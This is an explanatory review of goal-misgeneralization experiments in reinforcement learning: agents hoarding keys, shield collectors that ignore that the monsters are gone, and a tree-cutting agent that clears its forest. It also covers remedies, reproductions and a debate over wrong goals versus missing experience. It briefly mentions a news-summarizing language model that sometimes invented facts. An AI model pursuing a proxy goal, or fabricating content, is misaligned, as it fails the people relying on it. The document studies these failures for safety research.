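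Their alternative estimates regret from how far the agent falls short of the critic's predictions within a run. If the critic predicts a high return at some point and the agent then earns much less, the agent probably missed an opportunity. If the value estimates are accurate and the environment is predictable, the highest return predicted during the run, counting rewards already earned, can't exceed what the best policy would achieve. Subtracting the agent's expected return from that maximum therefore gives a lower bound on regret. Mead and colleagues report better results than with existing estimates, both for methods that replay levels and for methods that learn to generate them.

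This might work well for surplus keys. A critic trained mostly where keys are scarce could easily predict a high return when it sees ten of them, and when the actual return fell short, such levels would move up the ranking. But a critic can also be wrong about levels that nobody can solve. Mead and colleagues address this by scoring any level the agent has never solved as zero, which could hide the levels where it always fails. Their experiments do not establish whether the method works for surplus keys, and no follow-up from 2026 appears to use the keys-and-chests game.

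### What the remedy requires

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include levels that expose the proxy goal once a method has found them. The designer need not know what the proxy goal is or which levels would expose it. When the generator produced no such levels, replay had none to store, and ACCEL's usual edits could not create any.

The researchers also tried edits that could change a level's type. In the key game, a coin flip decided whether an edited level would have few keys or few chests. ACCEL then filled its store with distinguishing levels under either measure of regret, even when the generator supplied none. A more cautious version changed a level's type only occasionally and produced levels with many keys no more often than the generator did. With estimated regret, this version did as badly in the key game as ordinary ACCEL. The coin flip thus solved the problem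 largely by making levels with many keys common, which is much easier to arrange for someone who already suspects that surplus keys are the problem.

The other assumption is that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. This holds in the key game, where a chest is worth 1 however many keys there are. But a designer may well have written a reward that is wrong in unusual situations they never thought about, and an adversary that seeks out such situations would then train the agent on the error.

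It is also unclear whether the correction extends to other numbers of keys and chests. The researchers tested agents on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the same numbers as in the levels that corrected them. An agent could pass by learning one way to play when keys are scarce and another when they are plentiful, without ever comparing the number of keys with the number of chests. The researchers ran a stricter test in the maze where cheese is usually in one corner. The corrective levels moved the cheese only a limited distance from the corner, and the test levels placed it anywhere. Adversarial training sometimes produced agents that found the cheese, while domain randomization did poorly at every distance. A comparable test in the key game would use numbers that never occur in training, such as six keys and two chests.

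## The agent that keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone

In the experiments with keys, researchers changed the mazes after training, but in the shield experiment the agent causes the change itself. Shah and colleagues built a game called Monster Gridworld, in which an agent needs shields to get rid of the monsters that chase it. An agent that plays well soon has no monsters left, after which shields are useless. Agents trained only in short episodes, where monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields anyway.

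### The rules of the game

The world is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and the agent sees all of it. An episode starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Each apple the agent collects gives a reward of 1. The monsters chase the agent, and it gets a reward of −1 each time one reaches it when it has no shield. If the agent has a shield, there is no penalty, and the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent can hold at most ten shields. At each step a monster has a 20% chance of moving twice, which makes monsters slightly faster than the agent on average.

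Shields almost certainly reappear after the agent picks them up, although the published rules do not specify this. The game starts with five shields, and destroying the five monsters uses them all. Yet the videos that Shah and colleagues released show an agent collecting many more after the last monster has gone. A limit of ten would also serve no purpose if there were only ever five shields. Monsters apparently do not reappear, but apples very probably do, since otherwise an agent could collect all five early on and have nothing left to do for most of a long episode.

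### What a shield is worth

A shield earns no reward, so it is valuable only for the hits it prevents. It is worth nothing once the monsters are gone, but while one remains it can save more than one point, because a monster that hits an unshielded agent survives and can hit it again. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an unshielded agent that receives rewards of −1, −1 and −2, the last presumably for two hits in one step. If a monster would otherwise hit the agent three times before the episode ends, the shield that destroys it saves three points, ignoring discounting. At the start of a long episode, a shield can therefore easily be worth more than an apple.

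The number of shields an agent can use is also limited. A shielded collision removes one monster and one shield, so once the agent has a shield for every remaining monster, further shields are useless.

| Moment in the episode | Monsters left | Shields in hand | Shields still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| After picking up three shields | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| After two shielded collisions | 3 | 1 | 2 |
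| After picking up two more shields | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| After three more shielded collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can therefore use at most five shields in an episode, however long the episode lasts. It may already have enough shields while some monsters remain, as the fourth row shows. A perfect agent would therefore compare the shields it holds with the monsters left, much as a perfect key collector would compare keys with chests. A simpler policy of collecting shields while monsters are around and apples afterwards works almost as well, and the agents trained on longer episodes learned roughly this policy.

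An agent that fetches a useless shield loses time it could spend collecting apples. If five apples lie at random on an open grid of this size, the nearest one is typically four or five steps away, and the same goes for shields, so a special trip for a useless shield means about one fewer apple. Suppose the agent has 150 steps left when the last monster dies. It could collect roughly 33 apples in that time. If it first filled its inventory with ten shields, it would collect about ten fewer, a loss of 30%. This is a rough estimate, but the mistake clearly does more harm here than in the key game, where an agent could gather every spare key and lose less than a tenth of its return.

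### Short and long episodes

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200. They used ten random seeds, dropped the best and the worst, and averaged the rest. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, 15 times as many as the 2022 key collector. The agents with the shortest episodes therefore had at least 120 million episodes of training, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain their behavior.

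In the test, the agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. In the videos, a 100-step agent picks up shields early, then goes almost only for apples once the monsters are gone. A 25-step agent also starts with shields but never switches completely to apples.

The agents trained on 200 steps provide a comparison that the first key experiment lacked, because their count includes the shields that any agent steps on by accident. An agent walking five steps to an apple crosses four other cells, and with five shields on 196 cells, it will step on one in about one trip in ten. If the 25-step agents collect more shields than the 200-step agents, the difference needs another explanation.

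The length of training episodes matters because destroying the monsters takes time. If the nearest shield is always four or five steps away, collecting five takes 20 to 25 steps, and the monsters still have to run into the agent. A 25-step episode would usually end at about the time the agent stops needing shields. If a skilled agent destroys the last monster on step 40, it spends no time without monsters in a 25-step episode, 60 steps in a 100-step episode and 160 in a 200-step episode. In the longer episodes, more than half of its experience would be in situations where fetching a shield means collecting fewer apples.

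This may explain why 100 steps worked as well as 200. In the key game, it was enough for 10% of levels to be distinguishing ones. The share of a 100-step episode spent without monsters is probably several times that, and the mistake loses more reward. The experiment does not show where between 25 and 100 steps the behaviour changes. Training agents on 40- or 50-step episodes would help narrow this down, because they would see an empty grid only at the end of their better episodes.

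A few of the 25-step episodes may also have ended with every monster dead. If this happened in 1 episode in 1,000, each agent would have encountered it at least 120,000 times. But only a step or two would have remained, and spending them on a shield would lose the agent a fraction of an apple. As with rare distinguishing levels in the key game, the average reward lost would be too small for training to correct the behavior reliably.

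Early in an episode, the 200-step agents had at least as much reason to value shields as the 25-step agents did. A shield picked up on the third step is, if anything, worth more in a 200-step episode, because the monster it destroys would have had much longer to do damage. But the 200-step agents also had experience of an empty grid, where shields are worthless.

### A change the agent brings about itself

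The test used the same grid and rules as training, and started with the same numbers of monsters, shields and apples. For the first 25 steps, a 25-step agent is in the kind of situation it trained in, and it does well. Shah and colleagues point out that the distribution shift that matters comes later, when the monsters are gone, and that the agent causes it by destroying them.

An agent that had never learned to use shields would not have this problem, because it would spend all 200 steps being chased, a situation familiar from training. The better an agent is at the task it was trained for, the sooner it reaches a situation it has never seen. Someone would find nothing wrong by checking the skilled agent's first 25 steps or by checking that the test game was the same as the training game.

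The longer episode still matters because it gives the agent time to kill the monsters and then waste steps collecting shields. The extra length might also affect an agent directly, for example if it kept a memory of earlier steps and had never had to keep one for so long. This could be tested by placing an agent trained on 25-step episodes in a grid with no monsters for 25 steps. If it still went for shields, the extra length could not be the cause.

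A 25-step agent might recover if its training continued with longer episodes, judging by the 100-step agents. An unskilled agent is bad at collecting shields, so early in training even a 100-step episode would usually have ended with monsters still alive. The 100-step agents therefore probably learned that shields were valuable before they learned when to stop collecting them. They had given up the habit by the end of training, so it can't have been very hard to unlearn.

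In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps to reach a different object, and tested them in mazes containing two objects. The preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second goal did not have.

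That result gives limited reason to worry about the shield agent. In the second stage, the basic version of the training mazes contained only the new object. An agent could not go for the old one, so training put no pressure on it to lose the preference. A shield agent that moved on to 200-step episodes would lose apples every time it fetched a useless shield, so its habit would be more likely to fade. Brown and Young's agents do suggest, though, that a habit can survive further training that never tests it.

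### Partway between apples and shields

The 25-step agents still collected apples as well as shields. Their behaviour fell somewhere between the intended behaviour, which was to switch to apples once shields were no longer useful, and pursuing shields at the expense of everything else. Shah and colleagues therefore describe the misgeneralized goal as collecting apples and shields, using "goal" purely to describe behaviour.

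One would expect this from the training. Apples gave a reward of 1 in every episode, whatever the monsters were doing, so nothing trained the agents to stop pursuing them. The agents also had some evidence that shields lose their value. Within 25 steps, an agent could go from facing five monsters with no shield to facing two monsters with two shields, at which point an apple was the better choice. A network that had learned to value shields less as the agent's need for them fell might value them even less, but still somewhat, once the need disappeared.

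Other trained agents have shown similar mixtures. In the 2023 workshop paper *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger trained agents in a simple environment that left some of their goals unspecified. They found that the agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that it was often impossible to explain which one an agent chose.

Brown and Young found more order in their mazes. They gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the probability of the agent choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

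P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores. If they are equal, the agent chooses each object half the time. If A leads by 2, the agent chooses it 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs they had tested and then predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each of the remaining pairs. They were right in about 90% of cases, although nothing in training had required the agents to be consistent about objects they had never seen together.

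A 25-step shield agent might be similar. It could have a steady preference that is partly for apples and partly for shields, and on an empty grid its choice would also depend on which was closer. One could test this by placing one apple and one shield at equal distances from the agent, with no monsters, and counting how often it went to each. The totals from a 200-step episode don't isolate the agent's preferences, because they also depend on where the items happened to be.

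The averages would also fall in between if half of the agents had switched entirely to apples while the other half went on collecting only shields. The videos show a single agent collecting both, which counts against this explanation in at least some cases. Shah and colleagues label the most prominent videos as cherry-picked, but they also provide randomly selected ones.

Dropping the best and worst seeds makes such differences harder to see. It is reasonable to drop them so that one unusual run does not distort the average, and if the other eight agents collect too many shields on average, removing two cannot have created the effect. But the unusual agents may be the interesting ones. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports outliers in behaviour outside the training conditions, caused only by the random seed. If one agent in ten hoarded shields and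 never touched an apple, or one learned the intended behaviour from short episodes alone, a trimmed average could hide it.

### How much adjustment the result took

Rohin Shah, one of the study's lead authors, later described how the experiment came about. Maximilian Kaufmann had asked him on the AI Alignment Forum how hard the examples had been to find and whether they had taken much "coaxing" (*All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*). Shah replied from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong.

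From the beginning, the researchers wanted to show that an agent that needed shields during training would keep collecting them over longer periods, when apples mattered more, because shields had been so important before. Getting a fairly clean result took quite a bit of experimenting with the game, and Shah gave two examples of what went wrong.

At first the agents ran away from the monsters and did not collect shields. The researchers fixed this by making the monsters faster. On an open grid, a monster that moves at the agent's speed never catches up with a fleeing agent. If the monster has a 20% chance of moving twice each step, it gains one cell every five steps on average, so a monster that starts five cells behind will catch the agent after about 25 steps. With five monsters and a wall on every side, one will usually catch the agent sooner. Running away then only delays the first hit,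 and the agent has to destroy the monsters to collect apples without being attacked.

In the other case, the agents did not learn to plan a route and seemed to move more or less at random. Shah was not sure why. He thought the apples and shields might have been too close together for planning to help much, and that the team had probably reduced the number of items or enlarged the grid.

To some extent, the researchers did keep changing the game until it gave them the result they wanted, but both of the adjustments Shah described were needed to test whether agents overvalue shields. An agent that runs from monsters never learns to value shields, so it can't overvalue them later, and an agent that wanders at random would show at most a capability failure. Neither change rewarded collecting shields on an empty grid, and both made the intended task clearer or harder. The researchers also compared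 agents trained in the same version of the game, so faster monsters alone cannot explain why the 25-step agents took more shields than the 200-step agents.

The adjustments limit what one can conclude about the size of the effect. When researchers try several versions of a game and publish the one with the cleanest result, the effect in that version tends to be larger than in a typical one. Nobody outside the team knows how many versions they tried or, most importantly, whether there were some in which competent agents trained on short episodes switched to apples without trouble. Repeating the experiment with slightly slower monsters, a larger grid or more apples would show how much the effect depends on the exact settings.

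The adjustments are even more informative about how often goal misgeneralization happens. Shah recalled that the team had tried many other ideas that never became good enough to publish. In one, they expected a language model used to summarize news articles to invent facts when given essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour was mostly odd and did not look like the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that examples designed to show goal misgeneralization provide little evidence of how often it happens. When they announced the paper, they invited others to study how likely it is in practice.

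Shah said that one of their examples, the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres, had taken no coaxing because the team came across it in earlier research. Another commenter suggested that agents stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal only in unusual circumstances. Shah agreed about the systems of the time, but did not expect this to remain true as systems became more general and capable.

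No independent group seems to have repeated the shield experiment. The open-source library *jaxgmg*, which provides small games for studying goal misgeneralization, includes one called Monster World, but its documentation reports no results from training agents on it. None of the three games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* has monsters, so nobody knows how well adversarial training levels would work here. An adversary that could remove monsters from the starting grid could easily expose the mistake.

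Shah and colleagues tried the idea with an agent that never stops learning, in a world that never resets. The agent typically failed to learn even to collect shields. After spending quite a while on the problem, they removed the shields from the game, and this simpler version became the experiment with trees.

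## The agent that cuts down all its trees

Once the shields were gone, the agent began to learn, and Shah recalled that the experiment then needed only a little tuning. The new game, Tree Gridworld, is a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees, and the agent sees all of it. Cutting down a tree gives a reward of 1 and removes the tree. New trees grow on random empty cells, but less often when fewer trees are standing.

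Shah and colleagues ran this game without episodes. The agent acted and learned in one unbroken run, and no reset restored the trees if it cut them all down. To collect experience faster, they ran 256 copies of the grid at once, all with the same policy. Each copy fetched the latest version of the policy every 128 steps.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that in a world that never resets, an agent has to learn from situations its own earlier behaviour produced, such as the bare ground left after it has cut down all the trees.

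### How the trees grow back

When fewer than ten trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears at a given step is

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

where n is the number of trees standing and n_max is ten. In the published run, r_max was 0.3 and r_min was one in a million. With five trees, for example, log 6 divided by log 11 is about 0.75, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.22. With no trees, log 1 is zero, so only the minimum remains.

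| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 3.5 steps |
| 7 | 0.26 | 3.8 steps |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4.5 steps |
| 3 | 0.17 | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 0.09 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

An agent can't keep cutting more trees than grow back, so the middle column is also the highest average reward per step it can sustain at each level. Over 1,000 steps, it can cut about 288 trees if it keeps nine standing and 87 if it keeps one.

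Thinning the forest from nine trees to five slows its growth by only 22%. Cutting the last tree is much worse, because the agent earns a reward of 1 but then waits a million steps on average for the next tree to appear. If the agent leaves the last tree alone, a second one grows after about 12 steps, and the grid has all ten again after about 50.

Recovery from bare ground is therefore slow only until the first tree appears. If all 256 copies are bare, a tree grows in one of them about every 3,900 steps. That copy soon has a full forest unless the agent cuts the tree, which leaves the copy bare again. Each copy has to wait for its own first tree, and after 690,000 steps about half would still have none.

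### Why only a skilled agent does damage

A clumsy agent can't destroy the forest, because the trees grow back faster than it cuts them. With five trees in random positions, the nearest is typically about three steps away. An agent that always heads straight for it cuts roughly 0.33 trees per step, while only 0.22 grow back. An agent half as fast cuts about 0.17, which is less than the regrowth. When one tree is left, it is six or seven steps away on average, so the fast agent cuts about 0.15 trees per step and the slow one about 0.08, while 0.09 grow back.

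These figures are rough, and the last trees an agent cuts will tend to be further away. But they show how an agent can improve for a long time without harming the forest, then start destroying it once it gets a little faster. A fully greedy agent would probably clear a grid of ten trees in about 100 steps.

### From random moves to restraint

The number of trees on the grid depends on past cutting as well as on the current policy, so it is a poor guide to what the agent has learned. Shah and colleagues therefore measured the policy separately, using a score they call affinity. They placed n trees at random, let the policy run for 200 steps, and replaced every felled tree immediately so that the number stayed at n. The affinity is

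a = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_greedy − R_random)

where the three returns are those of the agent, of a policy that moves at random, and of a policy that always goes for trees. Suppose that with five trees the random policy cuts 10 in 200 steps, the greedy one cuts 60 and the agent cuts 35. The agent's affinity is then 25/50, or 0.5. A score of 0 means that the agent cuts no more than random movement would, and a score of 1 means that it cuts as fast as the greedy policy. The researchers ran each version of the policy 100 times for every number of trees from one to ten.

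They mark four points in the run:

| Point in training | Trees usually standing | Affinity |
|---|---|---|
| A: random movement | 10 | About 0 |
| B: over-cutting | Falling, then none in most copies | Well above 0, even with 1 to 3 trees |
| C: restraint | Recovering | Near 0 with 1 to 3 trees |
| D: sustainable cutting | 6 to 9 | Near 0 with 1 to 6 trees, rising sharply from 7 |

At first the agent rarely bumps into a tree, and the grid is usually full of trees. As the agent gets better at cutting, its reward rises to a peak just before point B. It then cuts even the last few trees in most copies, and the reward stays near zero for a long time. By point C the agent has learned to leave the last one to three trees standing, and both the forest and the reward recover.

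The agent must have learned this restraint from the few trees that remained. Most copies were bare, but some still had trees, and a tree occasionally grew back in the bare ones. Whenever the agent happened to leave such a tree alone for a while, more trees grew and the agent received more reward.

By point D, the agent starts cutting heavily only when at least seven trees are standing, which is close to optimal. No tree can grow on a grid that already has ten, so an agent that lets the forest fill up loses some growth while it walks to the next tree. Keeping the number at seven instead of nine slows growth by only about 10% and leaves room for more trees to grow before the grid reaches ten.

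The figure showing these stages comes from a single run, which Shah and colleagues picked at random. They report that runs with other seeds showed the same phenomenon, but they don't say how many they ran or how long each collapse lasted.

They also tried the game with the minimum regrowth set to zero, so that a bare grid stays bare. The agent still cut down every tree, and it never recovered. The one-in-a-million chance of regrowth in the published version lets the agent recover from the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

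### Learning with and without a fresh start

The regrowth rule alone doesn't make collapse inevitable. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained agents to gather apples that grow back faster when more apples are nearby. If an agent strips an area completely, no apples grow there until the game resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode. A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably, and its returns improved steadily over training.

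If the apple gatherer stripped its map, it lost at most the rest of the episode, then started again with a full supply and could try something else. The tree agent's environment never reset, so one round of over-cutting left most of its copies with almost nothing to learn from. The two studies used different learning methods and maps, and the apple gatherer saw only part of its surroundings, so the comparison does not prove that the missing resets caused the collapse. It does suggest that an agent can learn restraint without a long failure if the environment keeps restoring its supply.

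When Perolat and colleagues put several agents on one map, the result looked more like Tree Gridworld. The agents gathered apples at random at first, then became so quick that they exhausted the supply, and their harvest per episode fell to less than half its starting level. Harvests recovered after the agents learned to knock one another out of the game for 25 steps at a time, which left fewer of them harvesting at once.

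The cause was different, though. In a group, an agent that eats fewer apples leaves more for its rivals, so eating fewer may not benefit even an agent that understands how apples grow. The tree agent was alone in each grid, so it would have kept the whole benefit of cutting fewer trees.

### A way of acting that stops paying

The agent in Tree Gridworld, if anything, undervalues an instrumental item, the standing tree. A standing tree earns nothing, but it makes new trees more likely and so leads to later reward. Felling a tree earns reward directly, so the agent isn't overvaluing an instrumental item when it cuts trees down. At point B, it treats standing trees as if they were worth only the one point it gets for felling each one.

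While the agent was slow at cutting down trees, every gain in speed brought more reward. Once it could cut them faster than they grew back, further gains reduced its reward over the long run. As in the shield experiment, the agent's own success created the conditions in which its behaviour, here cutting as fast as possible, stopped working.

### A wrong goal or missing experience

Shah and colleagues count the collapse as goal misgeneralization. Since the run has no separate test phase, they treat everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as training and whatever comes next as the test. Until just before point B, the agent was so slow that getting faster was always better. Its experience therefore fitted a range of goals, from cutting sustainably to cutting as fast as possible. When the forest thinned, its behaviour was close enough to cutting as fast as possible that it wiped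 out the trees.

A commenter in the forum discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* interpreted the same result as a capability failure. The commenter argued that the agent did eventually reach the intended goal, and that it nearly wiped out the trees first because a simple learner has to make a mistake before it can learn from it.

Shah and colleagues' own explanation also supports this reading, which is a problem for them. If the agent's early experience could not separate the two goals, it also could not have taught the agent what happens when few trees are left. An agent might want as many trees as possible over the long run but expect them to keep growing at the same pace whatever it does. Before the collapse, it would cut just as fast as an agent that cares only about speed.

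The supposed wrong goal, "chop trees as fast as possible", is also very close to the intended one. An agent that tries to cut as many trees as possible over 1,000 steps has to let them grow back, so the two goals differ only for an agent that plans only a short way ahead. The agent may instead have had the right goal but discounted future rewards too heavily.

The arithmetic makes this unlikely. If one tree is left, the agent can cut it for a reward of 1 and then get practically nothing. Or it can leave that tree standing and cut each new one that appears, waiting about 11.5 steps for it and then walking six or seven steps. The second plan is worth about 5 with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 18 with 0.997. The discount factor has to fall to about 0.96 before the two plans are equally good. An agent that let the forest fill up first would earn still more, so these figures understate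 the value of restraint.

Shah and colleagues do not state the discount factor for this experiment. They trained the agent with V-MPO, an actor-critic method, and based their settings for a related experiment on those in the paper that introduced it. That paper, *V-MPO* (2019), used 0.997 for agents that learned a single Atari game and 0.99 for agents that learned many. Either value would make it worth sparing the last tree. The training run is better evidence that the discount factor was high enough, because the agent went from wiping out the forest to managing it well, and nothing suggests that anyone changed the discount factor in between.

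The agent's learning may also have broken down, since standard methods often struggle in worlds that never end. *Jelly Bean World* (2020) describes agents in another endless gridworld that seemed to learn well for about a million steps, then did worse and eventually got stuck and collected no reward. A long period without reward is therefore not enough to show that an agent has a wrong goal. In the tree experiment, however, the affinity scores show that the agent at point B still went for trees when there were any, so it had not lost its skill.

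That leaves missing experience as the main alternative to a wrong goal, and the available evidence doesn't separate the two well. The long period of near-zero reward is weak evidence that the agent stubbornly kept cutting despite the consequences, because on bare ground it has almost no chance to either cut or spare a tree. If all the copies were empty, the researchers would have to run them for 3,900 steps to see how it treated one new tree. A better measure of stubbornness would be how many times the agent cut the last tree before it learned to spare it, which the paper does not report.

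The agent may also have had little warning. A fully greedy policy could clear a grid in about 100 steps, fewer than the 128 steps between updates to a copy's policy. The real agent had more time because it became greedy gradually, and it could have learned from trees appearing less often. But it could learn about the worst consequence, a wait of a million steps, only by cutting down the last tree in a grid.

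The critic's value estimates from just before the collapse would help explain it. If the critic predicted a high return for a grid with one tree left, as though the forest would soon regrow whatever the agent did, the agent misunderstood regrowth. If the critic predicted a low return from cutting down the last tree and the actor cut it down anyway, ignorance would be a poor explanation. Shah and colleagues published no such estimates.

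Starting some grids with only one or two trees would probably prevent the collapse, but it would not settle the dispute, because the agent would both see how slowly a thin forest grows and be penalised for pursuing speed. A better test would put ten trees back in every grid just after the first collapse. An agent that had only lacked experience should then need far fewer further collapses to learn restraint than one with a firmly established wrong goal.

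A distinction in later work by some of the same researchers fits the rival reading. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, in which the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm. One of its examples of a mistake is an AI agent that burns out a power line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The first deforested grids look much like mistakes of this kind. However, the paper uses "knowing" very broadly and includes a learned "instinctive" bias, so an agent that kept cutting down the last tree after many grids had gone bare might count as misaligned.

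In an interview quoted in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the tree experiment, acknowledged that goal and capability misgeneralization can be hard to tell apart. The review adds that pursuing a wrong goal may itself lead to a capability failure. Tree Gridworld is an extreme case, because once all the trees are gone, even a perfect agent can earn almost nothing.

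Part of the disagreement is about what makes an agent capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues list the capability for this game as "chopping trees at a given speed". An agent that can cut quickly can presumably also cut slowly. But this agent had no sign of when to slow down, which could be called a gap in its knowledge or a flaw in its goal.

Even "the right goal with a false belief" may overstate what the agent learned. In the affinity test, felled trees grow back at once, so leaving them standing only loses reward. The policy from point D still left small groups of trees alone for 200 steps. It had no reason to expect instant regrowth, and it cut so few trees that it had little chance to observe it. But its behaviour looks more like a response to the number of trees in view than the result of tracking how they grow.

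Missing experience therefore explains the first collapse at least as well as a wrong goal does, and it assumes less about the agent. The collapse is still a failure, and it happened with correct rewards. In the version with no minimum regrowth, the agent's ignorance did as much damage as a wrong goal would have, and the agent never reached the success the commenter pointed to.

### The unfinished reproduction

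Shah and colleagues did not release the code for Tree Gridworld. In 2024 Amy Andrews rebuilt the game from the published description during a four-week project for a BlueDot Impact alignment course. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes the rebuilt game, Treechop.

Treechop keeps the 10-by-10 grid and the regrowth of trees, but it is a Procgen-style game with drawn graphics. The agent therefore has to recognise trees in a picture, whereas the original agent received grids of yes-or-no values. Andrews also added a 20-by-20 version and an option that leaves a stump for a few steps after the agent fells a tree. The training code came from Langosco and colleagues and used PPO instead of V-MPO.

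Andrews got the agent training and recorded it after around 100,000 steps, which took about an hour on an ordinary processor. This shows that the game works, but the run was far too short to test the original finding. If Treechop uses the same minimum regrowth, a grid that the agent cleared early would have had only about a 1 in 10 chance of growing even one tree by then. Andrews had not yet added the affinity measure or a count of the trees standing, so the recording could not show whether the agent was moving through the four stages.

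Andrews originally planned to repeat the whole experiment and then examine the network to find out why the agent cut down too many trees, but scaled the plan back because setting up the computing was too much work for the time available. No completed reproduction seems to have followed, although Andrews estimated that the full training run would take 30 hours on a rented graphics processor and cost about £45.

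## What the three cases share and where they differ

In all three games, getting another key or shield or felling another tree was worthwhile only up to a point. The number of keys an agent can use depends on how many chests are left, the number of shields on how many monsters are alive, and the number of trees it can safely fell on how many are standing. The agents learned their habits in training, where these quantities varied but seldom far enough to make one more item useless or harmful, so an agent that ignored them lost almost no reward.

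### What one more item is worth

The marginal value of an item is the difference that getting one more of it makes to the agent's return:

Δ = r + γᵈV₁ − V₀

Here r is the reward for the item itself, counted in full for simplicity, and d is the number of extra steps it takes to get the item. V₀ is the value of continuing without the item, and V₁ is the value of continuing with it, with d fewer steps left in the episode.

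For a key, r is zero. Suppose an agent already holds one key, and a second key would add 10 steps to its route. Two chests stand side by side 20 steps away. The agent can open one chest without the second key, for a discounted return of 0.98, or both chests with it, for 1.94, so the second key has a marginal value of 0.96. If there is only one chest, the detour just delays opening it, and the marginal value is −0.01. A useless key that lies directly on the route has a marginal value of zero.

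The gain from the useful key is nearly 100 times the loss from the useless one. An agent that couldn't tell them apart would do best to fetch every key if at least about 1 in 100 were useful. Real agents can see the chests and could do better, but the example shows that training puts little pressure on them to check.

The payoffs for shields are less lopsided. A shield that prevents three hits has a marginal value of about 2, because fetching it means forgoing about one apple. Once the agent has a shield for every remaining monster, another shield has a marginal value of about −1. An agent that couldn't tell useful shields from useless ones should stop making special trips when fewer than a third of them were useful, which may help explain why longer training episodes corrected the shield agents so thoroughly. Shah and colleagues found that, once the monsters were gone, agents trained on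 100- or 200-step episodes picked up shields at roughly the same rate as an agent moving at random.

Felling a tree gives an immediate reward of 1, so any loss comes from slower growth afterwards. The figures in the table below follow from the published regrowth rule if the agent keeps the forest at the new level, fells whatever grows and spends no time walking. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent loss counts for about as much as the same loss over 100 undiscounted steps.

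| Trees standing, before and after | Change in growth over 100 steps | Marginal value of felling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 9 | +28.8 | +29.8 |
| 9 to 8 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| 5 to 4 | −2.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 to 1 | −5.1 | −4.1 |
| 1 to 0 | −8.7 | −7.7 |

Felling the tenth tree is so valuable because nothing can grow on a full grid. The losses are small when the grid is slightly less full, and the agent that eventually recovered kept between six and nine trees. Early in the run, though, the agent was so clumsy that its grids were usually full, which meant it began learning when felling a tree was worth the most.

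Shah and colleagues call a feature of the world "fixed" if it stays the same throughout training. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurants for its user's meetings before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking them during it. The surplus of chests in the key game was also a fixed feature. Shah and colleagues suggest varying such features systematically to find out what fraction of them lead to goal misgeneralization.

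### The three cases side by side

| | Keys | Shields | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent overvalues | Picking up keys | Picking up shields | Felling trees immediately |
| Whether it earns reward itself | No | No | Yes, 1 per tree |
| What changes | Keys outnumber chests | The monsters are gone | The forest thins |
| Who causes the change | The researchers | The agent, given a longer episode | The agent |
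| How researchers measured the failure | Videos and return in 2022; return and keys carried in 2025 | Shields and apples collected, compared with agents trained on longer episodes | Reward, trees standing and affinity |
| What removed it | No remedy tested in 2022; in 2025, more levels with many keys, or an adversary with exact regret | Training episodes of at least 100 steps | More learning after the collapse, provided trees could regrow |

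Each remedy gave the agent experience beyond the point where the marginal value changes sign. In the key game, someone had to supply suitable mazes. The shield agents reached that point on their own when training episodes were long enough, and the tree agent reached it by ruining most of its grids.

The tree agent also differs in what it could have learned beforehand. Shah and colleagues point out that the shield agent's training contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, because the agent received rewards for apples and never for shields. Someone reading a log of its episodes could have worked out that shields matter only because of monsters, and a log from the key game would likewise make it clear that only chests gave rewards. But the early log from Tree Gridworld would contain little except trees felled and points received, with hardly any evidence of what happens to a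 thin forest.

Even with the information in the log, an agent can learn to fetch shields without learning what they are for, because training reinforces moves that led to reward whether or not the agent worked out why.

### Why an agent might learn the proxy

Langosco and colleagues regard their two conditions for goal misgeneralization, varied training and a proxy that later diverges from the intended goal, as easy to meet. Almost every real-world problem requires varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies. The outcome then depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on one solution when several fit the same experience.

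Agents can rely on a proxy that does not match the intended goal perfectly, but how imperfect the match can be may depend on the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then enlarged the region in which it could appear. Somewhat to their surprise, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The proxy was easier to remove when Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment. Varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

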